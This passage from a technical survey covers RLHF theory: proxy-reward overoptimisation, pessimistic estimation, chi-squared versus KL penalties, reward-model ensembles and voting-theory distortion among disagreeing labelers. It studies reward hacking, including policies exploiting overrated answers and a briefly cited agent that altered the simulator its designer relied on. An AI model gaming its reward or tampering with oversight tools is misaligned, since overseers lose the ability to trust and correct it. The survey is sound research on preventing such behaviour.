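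### Weaker agents and newer proxies

Limiting the agent's capability can make the same flawed proxy helpful instead of harmful. Marklund and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps the agent near the best policies available without any information. They prove that for any positive limit on the number of bits a proxy carries, some proxy within that limit gives a better result than $V_0$ at some penalty strength. This requires only that those uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. They call the result "Goldilocks' Law".

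This follows from the covariance formula, because with a very strong penalty, true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and even a little information is enough to make that covariance positive. The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which could be tiny, or a way to find the right penalty. Keeping a language model near its reference policy and stopping its training early both limit optimisation in this sense, although a pretrained reference policy is already very different from an uninformed one.

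The other option is to keep correcting the proxy. The information bound assumes that the designer chooses the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so the proxy has to cover every group of outcomes. If the designer could wait until the attainable group is known, the simple case above would need information about that group alone, and the requirement would fall from billions of bits to a few. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could give feedback while they watch the agent act, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Karwowski and colleagues propose using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward before continuing training.

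None of these theorems covers a proxy that changes during training, so it is still unclear how much updating the proxy improves safety. Updating can help only if the designer learns of a dangerous outcome before the agent brings it about, and judges it correctly. In the energy-grid example, the agent had altered the simulator that the designer would have relied on.

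## What can be guaranteed from a finite set of comparisons?

A single comparison can ruin a reward model. Suppose people have compared answers A and B thousands of times, and a new answer, C, is then compared once with A and wins. Under maximum likelihood, the fitted scores are those that make the observed results most probable. The probability of C's win, $\sigma(r(C)-r(A))$, keeps rising as $r(C)$ grows, and no other comparison involves C, so the best fit gives C an infinite score. A policy that maximises the score then always answers C. Even if C's true reward is 1 below A's, C wins such a comparison 27% of the time.

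Real reward models give finite scores because their weights are finite and training stops early. But *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that limiting the scores doesn't solve the problem.

### A failure that more data doesn't cure

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an answer, with a limit on the size of the weights. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a language model. Their counterexample has four answers, which we can picture as combinations of two features. A wild guess lowers the reward by 1, and clear formatting raises it by 0.1.

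| Answer | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 |
| Formatted | 0.1 | 0 |
| Guess | −1 | $M$ |
| Formatted guess | −0.9 | $M-1$ |

All but one of the $M$ comparisons are between the two guesses, and the last is between the guess and the plain answer. The fit accurately learns the value of formatting, but its estimate of the value of guessing depends on one comparison. When the guess wins that comparison by luck, the fit gives guessing a positive weight, and the policy picks one of the guesses, which are at least 1 worse than the best answer. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 however large $M$ is.

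The fit does converge in a weaker sense, since Zhu and colleagues show that its error, averaged over comparisons like those in the data, shrinks as $\sqrt{d/M}$. But a mistake of size 1 about guessing affects only one comparison in $M$, so it adds about $1/\sqrt M$ to that average. This is another case of the error-regret mismatch from the previous section.

### Scoring each policy by its worst case

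The proposed remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps every set of weights that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting set. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. In the example, both guesses get low scores because the data barely constrain the value of guessing. The formatted answer gets a good score, even though nobody has compared it, because the data tightly constrain the value of formatting.

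The proof is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, $\underline J(\pi)$ its pessimistic score, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises $\underline J$, and $\pi^*$ any policy we would like to match. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\underline J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\underline J(\pi^*)-\underline J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\underline J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\underline J$. The last one can't be positive either, as long as the true weights are among those kept, because $\underline J$ then never exceeds $J$. The regret is therefore at most $J(\pi^*)-\underline J(\pi^*)$, which reflects only our uncertainty about $\pi^*$. This bound doesn't depend on how wrong the reward model is about answers that $\pi^*$ never gives.

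With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the comparisons, this leads to

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c}{\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{M}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi_{\pi^*}-v\big)\Big\|,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The square root is the usual statistical error, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

The factor $1/\gamma$ is there because when one answer wins almost every time, its exact lead in reward is hard to estimate. When the largest reward gap is $\Delta$, $1/\gamma=2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$, which is about 5 for a gap of 1 and about 150 for a gap of 5. For the same bound on regret, measured in units of reward, a gap of 5 requires almost 900 times as many comparisons as a gap of 1.

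The norm at the end measures coverage. $\phi_{\pi^*}$ is the average feature vector of $\pi^*$'s answers, $v$ is a baseline such as the features of a common answer, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared answers differed in each feature. With the plain answer as the baseline, the norm is about 1 for the formatted answer and about $\sqrt M$ for the guess. That $\sqrt M$ cancels the $1/\sqrt M$ in the statistical error, so the bound for the guess doesn't improve as $M$ grows.

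Zhu and colleagues also prove that, over all problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the dependence on $d$, $M$ and coverage by more than a constant factor. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling limits what any method could gain from $M$ comparisons, whereas these bounds guarantee a minimum performance for a particular method.

The theory is weaker for neural networks. When the reward isn't linear in the weights, the error bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink as $M$ grows, and searching over all plausible weights becomes impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in InstructGPT, can serve the same purpose as the search. Later work shows that the choice of penalty matters a great deal.

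### Coverage without features

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage directly from the probabilities of answers:

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Lower values mean better coverage. The reference policy itself has $\mathcal C=1$, and a policy that always gives one answer has $\mathcal C=1/q$, where $q$ is the reference policy's probability of that answer. In the first section's worked example, the policy that always gives the useful answer, B, has $\mathcal C=3.4$, and the policy that always gives the invented bug, C, has $\mathcal C=100$.

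Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error over the reference policy's answers, which is where the training comparisons come from. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under another policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C_\pi}$. If training simply maximises the learned reward, the regret can be as large as

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C_{\pi^*}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C_{\hat\pi}}.$$

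We don't know in advance which policy $\hat\pi$ training will produce, so a guarantee of this kind requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every policy that training might produce well. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover $\pi^*$, the policy we want to match. If a guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, we can choose $\pi^*$ to be the best policy that the data cover well. We can also choose $\pi^*=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which ensures that the trained policy isn't much worse than the model we started from.

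A $\chi^2$ penalty gives such a guarantee. Suppose training maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\lambda\,\mathcal C_\pi$. Splitting the regret as before, we get

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C_{\pi^*}}+\lambda\,\mathcal C_{\pi^*}+\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C_{\hat\pi}}-\lambda\,\mathcal C_{\hat\pi}\Big).$$

The possible error grows as the square root of $\mathcal C_{\hat\pi}$, but the penalty grows in proportion to $\mathcal C_{\hat\pi}$, so the bracket never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\lambda)$, however far the policy moves. With $\lambda=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{\mathcal C_{\pi^*}})$, the regret is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathcal C_{\pi^*}}$.

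A KL penalty grows too slowly for this argument to work. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the reference policy gives an answer with probability $q=1/10{,}000$. The reward model could overrate this answer by as much as 1, but a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from the reference. Cancelling the error would therefore require $\lambda$ of about 0.11 with a KL penalty, compared with 0.0001 with the $\chi^2$ penalty. The problem is worse for rarer answers, because the possible error grows as $1/\sqrt q$ and KL only as $\log(1/q)$.

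### What a stronger penalty buys

Simply using a larger KL weight may prevent the policy from making use of small but real improvements. Here is an example adapted from one by Huang, Zhan and colleagues. Half of the reference policy's answers are answer A, worth 0.1. All other answers are worth 0, including a rare answer C, which the reference policy gives once in 20,000 tries. With 10,000 comparisons, there is a 37% chance that C never appears in the data. Suppose C doesn't appear, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1 but scores everything else correctly.

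| Penalty | P(A) | P(C) | True reward lost, compared with always giving A |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| KL, best $\lambda$ (0.145) | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| $\chi^2$, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

A small KL weight lets C dominate, while a large one keeps C rare but leaves the policy often giving worthless ordinary answers, because an advantage of 0.1 is too small to shift it far. If A were worth 0.5, as in the original example, a KL weight of 0.11 would lose only 0.01, so KL can work well when the real improvements are large. For a more elaborate problem, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no KL weight works well, and that the regret of DPO with its best weight shrinks exponentially more slowly than the regret of their method.

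That method, $\chi^2$ preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ as the implied reward of an answer, the new method uses

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The added ratio corresponds to a $\chi^2$ penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure $\chi^2$ penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the answer's reward from the policy. The method also clips extreme differences in implied reward.

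Several researchers have observed that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer in a comparison. The small-$\lambda$ KL policy in the table also shows how this can happen. When probability moves to an answer outside the data, every answer in the data becomes less likely.

### How much data would the guarantee need?

With a well-chosen penalty weight, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the regret is at most about

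$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal C_{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{M}}.$$

$R$ is the largest possible true reward, and $V$ limits the difference between the implied rewards of two answers. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent, so the reward no longer needs to be linear. The exponential factor, like $1/\gamma$ in the earlier bound, reflects the difficulty with lopsided comparisons.

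A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ could be about 11 billion. If we take the bound literally, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would take more than two trillion comparisons, even with $\mathcal C_{\pi^*}=2$ and without the factor $Ve^{2R}$. Networks generalise from far less data than this, so the useful part of the theorem is how the regret depends on coverage and $M$.

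The penalty weight is also hard to set, because its best value depends on $\mathcal C_{\pi^*}$, and we don't know which $\pi^*$ to aim for. A weight proportional to $1/\sqrt M$ gives a bound for every $\pi^*$ at once, but that bound grows with $\mathcal C_{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root, which makes it ten times larger at a coverage of 100.

A simpler proposal, made in 2024 papers by Liu, Cen, Fisch and their respective co-authors, keeps DPO and adds a supervised loss that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's answers. Moving probability to an unseen answer takes it away from these answers, so the loss discourages such moves unless the comparisons support them. In the second section's three-answer example, the loss would rule out the policy that puts almost everything on the answer missing from the data.

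The supervised term has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, but only if the set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set also belongs to it. The set of policies that a fixed network architecture can represent isn't convex. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without convexity, even in a problem with only two candidate reward functions. The supervised term may still help in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to language models.

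### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward

With an exact reward, best-of-$n$ needs only enough draws to include a good answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal answer and averages it over prompts. If that average is 6, best-of-600 fails to draw an optimal answer at most 1% of the time.

A learned reward adds a cost, because more draws also give the search more chances to find an overrated answer. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the reward model uses the same scale, and that the best answer has probability $q$ under the reference policy. Best-of-$n$ can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the average error on the answers it selects is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. The error on the best answer is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$. Adding the chance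 that the best answer never comes up gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;(1-q)^n+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt q}+\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

With $q=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.57 at $n=100$, falls to about 0.32 near $n=350$, and rises to 0.60 at $n=2{,}500$. This is a worst case, and the earlier experiments found much gentler declines. But it means the safe number of draws depends on how accurate the reward model is, whereas with an exact reward more draws never make the result worse.

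### Ensembles as a measure of doubt

Nobody can search over all the reward models that fit the data, but we can train a few and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble of about 3 to 10 reward models during training: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the rules that penalised disagreement reduced overoptimisation. They report that Eisenstein and co-authors reached similar conclusions for best-of-$n$ and PPO, but also found that the members of an ensemble can share the same failures. Using the lowest score could do worse than using the average when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar.

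Shared errors are a basic limit of the approach. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. Disagreement between models reflects only the individual parts, and averaging reduces only those. If the shared part makes up half of the error variance, even an infinite ensemble reduces the typical error by only 29%. If every model scores the invented bug at 5, perhaps because they all learned from the same labels or started from the same language model, the variance between their scores is zero, so no penalty is applied.

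Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain and let an adversary shift its distribution towards low values, at a cost of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The resulting pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r=-\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, this equals $\mu-s^2/(2\lambda)$. A very large $\lambda$ gives the average score and a very small $\lambda$ gives the lowest.

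The Gaussian version can fail badly when the models' scores fall into two separate groups. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 5 and two score it at 0, so the average is 4.

| $\lambda$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Average minus variance$/(2\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.52 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, the variance rule gives a score below that of every model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because five to ten models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for five models.

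The derivation sets the size of the variance penalty from the KL weight, so it no longer has to be tuned by hand. This relies on using the same $\lambda$ for the adversary as for the policy, which Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity. They also show that a Bayesian derivation gives the opposite sign, $\mu+s^2/(2\lambda)$, so that uncertainty raises the reward. We therefore need a reason beyond the mathematics to choose pessimism, which is that we care more about being fooled by a bad answer than about missing a good one. The paper contains no experiments, so we don't know whether the formula's penalty works better than a hand-tuned one.

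### Choosing which new answers to label

Pessimism works with a fixed dataset, but a developer who can collect new labels could instead find out whether the doubtful answers are good. Labelling more answers from the current model rarely covers the ones that matter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose better answers to label. A cheap judge, such as a language model, scores every answer, and experts score a small number of them. The developer uses the experts' scores to correct the judge, then trains the policy.

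Let $\rho$ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers for the experts, and $\hat r$ the corrected judge. If training reaches the exponential tilt, the regret satisfies

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\lambda}\;\Big(\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\rho(y)}\Big)\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(u-\hat r).$$

Here $\pi_t$ ranges over the policies that training would produce for rewards between $\hat r$ and the true reward $u$. The regret is relative to the best policy under the KL penalty, not the best policy overall. The variance is the error that remains after the correction, and the maximum measures how badly the labelled answers cover the policies $\pi_t$.

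Dandapanthula and colleagues then choose $\rho$ to make this maximum as small as possible in the worst case. For each answer, they take the highest probability it could have under any plausible reward, rescale these values to sum to one, and call the result the envelope. One way to sample from the envelope is to train a policy against the uncorrected judge, draw answers from it, and keep rare answers more often than common ones. This lets the developer see what the flawed judge would encourage before relying on it.

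The saving is large in a simple model where the judge overrates 1,000 bad answers and the base model gives any of them only once in 1,000 tries. The correction fixes only the answers that experts have labelled. Under enough optimisation pressure, about 20,000 labels on answers from the envelope are enough to correct every bad answer with 95% confidence. With answers from the base model, even 1.8 million labels would leave many uncorrected. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task (where a model may flatter the user), reward hacking persisted when the judge was corrected with base-model answers, but correcting it with envelope answers reduced the problem.

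The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this typically can't be verified. If the judge's reward is much further off than assumed, the judge could favour answers that the envelope hardly covers. The method also requires experts to give scores rather than comparisons.

When labelling continues throughout training, there is a case for optimism instead of pessimism. An overrated answer does little harm if people promptly label it and the reward model learns from the correction, but an underrated answer that the policy never gives may never be discovered. Li, Oh and Li (2025) point out in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that most methods rely on the policy's own randomness to find new answers, which can take a number of samples exponential in $1/\lambda$.

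Some earlier methods tried to encourage exploration by fitting the reward model to the comparisons with a bonus for letting the best policy score highly. Li and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty this bonus leaves the policy unchanged. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, so the fit can raise the bonus by adding the same amount to every score. Under several other penalties, the bonus even favours answers that the reference policy already gives often. Their corrected bonus favours rare answers, and policies trained with it generally did better than those trained without any bonus. Huang, Zhan and colleagues mention another form of optimism, which reverses the sign of the supervised loss described above and has a guarantee for labelling during training that does not require convexity.

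### When training can't reach the best policy

The guarantees so far assume that training finds the policy that maximises its objective. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that training can fail to find it even when the reward is exact. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO, follows the gradient of the average reward. In their example, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. In what they call coverage collapse, the probability of that answer falls almost to zero as training raises the average reward, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps.

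To see how it starts, suppose a model gives three answers, worth 1, 0.95 and 0, with probabilities of 17%, 70% and 13%. Each answer has one adjustable parameter. The gradient for that parameter is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so the parameter for the common answer worth 0.95 increases more than the one for the best answer. After one step of size 1, the average reward rises from 0.835 to 0.853, but the best answer's probability falls from 17.0% to 16.6%. Because the best answer is now rarer, its parameter increases even less in the next step.

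A KL penalty that ties the policy to the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty takes effect only when the probability of the best answer is already close to zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend using a strong penalty to improve the policy a little, then making the result the new reference policy and repeating. For policies that adjust only a final layer on top of fixed features, they prove that several algorithms of this kind reach a nearly optimal policy. The number of samples and steps depends on how often the base model gives optimal answers.

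With a learned reward, however, moving the reference removes some of the protection that a fixed one gives. If each round reaches the exponential tilt exactly, $k$ rounds with weight $\lambda$ lead to

$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{k\hat r/\lambda},$$

which is the policy that a single round with weight $\lambda/k$ would produce. In the first section's worked example, one round at $\lambda=2$ raises true utility from 0.51 to 0.60. Twenty rounds are equivalent to $\lambda=0.1$, where the policy always gives the invented bug and utility is 0.20. Resets therefore help the policy reach whatever the reward favours, and with a learned reward they need to go together with new labels or some other limit on the total distance.

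### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for pessimistic methods concern the average reward over prompts like those in the training data. With high probability over the comparisons, the trained policy earns nearly as much average reward as any policy that the data cover well, under the reward function that generated the comparisons. A policy can meet this guarantee and still do badly on a few prompts or for a few people. The table lists the conditions these guarantees require.

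| Assumption | Can a developer check it? | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model | Partly, with repeated comparisons among the same answers | The fitted reward need not match any real utility |
| The true reward is one that the model can represent | Only on answers like those in the data | Error remains even with unlimited data |
| The data cover the policy we want to match | For a given policy, yes; for the unknown best policy, no | The bound becomes too large to be useful |
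| Everyone shares one utility | Partly, if several people judge the same pairs | The guarantee concerns a reward that may be nobody's |
| Training finds the policy that maximises the objective | Not directly, though a stall may be a warning | The result can be far from the policy in the theorem |

One can check the Bradley-Terry model by testing whether log-odds add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. This test requires many judgements of the same pairs, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one. If the model fails, the aim may become a policy to which people prefer no other policy on average. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this under single-policy coverage alone, though a version of their method that trains against itself has a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition.

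A developer can estimate a policy's coverage by sampling its answers and averaging the ratio of the two probabilities, but rare answers can dominate that average. If a policy gives an answer 1% of the time and that answer has a one-in-a-trillion probability under the data distribution, a sample of 50 answers would miss it about 60% of the time and make the coverage look far better than it is.

Passing such tests doesn't show that users share a utility function. In the first section's example, where users disagree, answer X won 55% of its comparisons with answer Y. A Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 0.2 fits this perfectly, since any win rate between two answers corresponds to some gap. Coverage is also excellent if the reference policy gives each answer half the time. With more comparisons, the policy is guaranteed to get closer to always answering X, although Y has the higher average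 utility.

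## When people disagree, do comparisons reveal what is best on average?

In the first section's example of disagreement, three quarters of users value answer X 0.2 above answer Y, and the rest value Y 1 above X. Y is better on average, but X wins 55% of comparisons. X would also win 55% if every user valued it 0.04 above Y, and X would then be better on average. If each user makes only one comparison, both populations produce the same data, so a developer can't tell which answer is better on average, however many users take part.

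### What rankings hide

Voting theorists have long known this problem, because a ranked ballot records the order of a voter's preferences but not their intensity. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion to measure the resulting loss of utility. Distortion is the highest average utility that any candidate would give voters, divided by the average utility that the winner gives them, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the ballots.

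Suppose just over half of the voters rank candidate x above candidate y but value both at about 0.5, while the others value y at 1 and x at 0. A majority vote elects x, whose average utility is about 0.25, even though y's is about 0.75, so the distortion is about 3. In this example, each voter's utilities add up to 1. Without that restriction, the majority could value x at 0.01 and y at 0, and y's average utility would then be about 100 times x's.

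The classic bounds get worse as the number of candidates $m$ grows. Gölz and colleagues recount that, even with normalised utilities, distortion grows at least as fast as $m^2$ for any deterministic voting rule and $\sqrt m$ for any randomised rule. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, so these bounds would be useless for alignment.

Some well-regarded voting rules have infinite distortion. The Borda rule, for example, gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it. Suppose half of the voters rank four candidates in the order a, b, d, c, and the other half in the order c, b, d, a. Candidate b wins with an average of 2 points per voter, compared with 1.5 for a and c and 1 for d. If every voter values only their first choice, b has zero utility for everyone, while a and c have positive average utility.

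This problem is less severe when people's choices are random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who is indifferent between b and d picks b only half the time, so indifferent people no longer give b an advantage. With the same voters and $\beta=5$, a beats b 75% of the time, and a and c share the highest Borda score. How consistently a person chooses indicates how strong their preference is. If one person could judge the same pair afresh many times, we could calculate the exact utility gap from the log-odds of their choices. This is difficult in RLHF because the comparisons come from many people with different utilities.

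### Why average utility?

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) justify targeting the average with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person and society as a whole rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

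To see why, we can list everyone's expected utility for a prospect. Two prospects with the same list must be equally good for society, so the social value depends only on the list. Flipping a coin between two prospects averages both their lists and their social values, so social value must be a linear function of the list.

The theorem does not specify the weights, so equal weights need a further argument. Harsanyi argued that an impartial person, with an equal chance of being anyone, would rank prospects by average utility.

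The standard objection is that different people's utilities may not be comparable. A person's choices between prospects determine their utility only up to scale, so doubling or halving all their utilities changes none of those choices but can change the average. In the opening example, halving the minority's utilities means they value Y only 0.5 above X, which gives X the higher average. "Best on average" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how one person's units of utility compare with another's.

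Gölz and colleagues make two such decisions. They limit everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1, and they give everyone the same $\beta$. Sharing $\beta$ means that utility gaps are measured by how consistently people choose, so two people who each choose Y over X 90% of the time count as having the same utility gap. A careless labeler with strong feelings would look like a careful one with mild feelings. The results below assume this common scale.

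### The fitted reward ranks answers by Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that standard reward fitting on a mixed population ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating players in tournaments.

Let $D(z)$ be the probability of drawing answer $z$ for a comparison, and $p(y\succ z)$ the share of the population's comparisons between $y$ and $z$ that $y$ wins. The Borda score of $y$ is its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent,

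$$B(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,p(y\succ z),$$

where a comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the best Bradley-Terry fit is the point where the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which means

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=B(y).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted reward.

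Comparisons can fail to reveal what is best on average when labelers have conflicting instructions. In an invented example, a user asks a risky question, and half of the labelers have instructions to reward helpfulness while the other half have instructions to avoid harm. The example sets $\beta=5$ and samples each of three answers equally often.

| Answer | Utility, helpfulness labelers | Utility, harm-avoiding labelers | Average utility | Win rate against "full" | Win rate against "cautious" | Win rate against "off-topic" | Borda score |
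|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | – | 52% | 75% | 0.59 |
| Cautious | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 48% | – | 90% | 0.63 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% | – | 0.28 |

The full answer has the highest average utility, and it beats the cautious answer in a direct comparison. But the fitted reward ranks the cautious answer first, because the cautious answer beats the off-topic one much more often than the full answer does. Half of the labelers see no difference between the full answer and the off-topic one, so the full answer's win rate against it can't exceed 75%, however strongly the other half prefer the full answer. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and report the usual criticism that it rewards blandness.

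The off-topic answer is irrelevant to the choice between the other two, yet it changes their order. The full answer would come first if the off-topic answer made up less than about 10% of the answers drawn. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, because a language model may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another, and the number of paraphrases affects every answer's score. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though the developer must still decide which answers count as close.

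### How much influence do strong feelings have?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias describe the bias in terms of people instead of answers. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with their own weights $w_i$, and that the feature differences between compared answers are Gaussian. The fitted weights are then proportional to the population average of $c_iw_i$, where $c_i$ is the average variance of person $i$'s choices. People with strong feelings choose more predictably, so their $c_i$ is small.

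They conclude that people with extremely strong preferences end up with no influence at all, but under the Gaussian assumption such a person's influence $c_iw_i$ levels off, because $c_i$ shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of $w_i$. Someone whose typical utility gaps are ten times as large as someone else's (10 instead of 1, in log-odds) has about 1.9 times the influence, whereas true averaging would give them ten times as much.

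That can still be a serious loss. In an example from the same paper, 70% of people gain 1 from an option (again in log-odds) and 30% lose $M$. The option wins at least $0.7\times\sigma(1) \approx 51\%$ of its comparisons, so the fitted reward favours it however large $M$ is.

### Showing the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number. They use the term "hidden context" for influences on a label that the reward model can't observe, such as the labeler's instructions.

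The win rates in the table show how such a method can detect disagreement, because they fail the previous section's test of the Bradley-Terry model. The cautious answer beats the off-topic one 90% of the time, and the full answer beats the off-topic one 75% of the time. Under the model, the full answer should therefore beat the cautious one only about 24% of the time, but it does so 52% of the time. Letting the full answer's score vary between labelers can explain all three rates.

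A wide spread is a sign that an answer may be divisive, but the developer can't tell from it what to do. Avoiding divisive answers would favour the cautious answer here, which has the lower average. The spread could also mean that labelers find a particular answer hard to judge and choose erratically. The method also can't detect disagreement that doesn't affect the win rates.

### Populations that no method can tell apart

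Gölz and colleagues construct such a case, in which every answer has a win rate of one half against every other. With $\beta=5$, the population could look like this.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of answer a | Utility of every other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |

In a comparison between two answers other than a, everyone is indifferent, so each wins half the time. Answer a beats any other answer at a rate of

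$$0.199\,\sigma(5)+0.801\,\sigma(-0.5)\approx 0.198+0.302=0.5.$$

Yet a's average utility is 0.199, and every other answer's is 0.080, so a is 2.48 times as good.

If each user makes one comparison, the dataset is a series of fair coin flips, however large it is, and would look the same if any other answer were the special one. With 100 answers, every method must pick at least one of them no more than 1% of the time, and that answer could be a. The method's average utility is then at most 0.081, and the distortion is at least 2.45. With more answers, this lower bound approaches 2.48.

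To get the general bound, let the majority value the other answers at $\varepsilon$ and let the minority make up a share $s$ of the population. All win rates are one half when

$$s\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)=(1-s)\,\big(\sigma(\beta\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big).$$

Answer a is worth $s$ on average and the others are worth $(1-s)\varepsilon$. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{s}{(1-s)\,\varepsilon}=\frac{\sigma(\beta\varepsilon)-\frac12}{\varepsilon\,\big(\sigma(\beta)-\frac12\big)}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\qquad\text{as }\varepsilon\to0.$$

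The limit uses the fact that $\sigma$ has slope $1/4$ at zero. No method that is given only one comparison per person can guarantee lower distortion than this when there are many answers.

| $\beta$ | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

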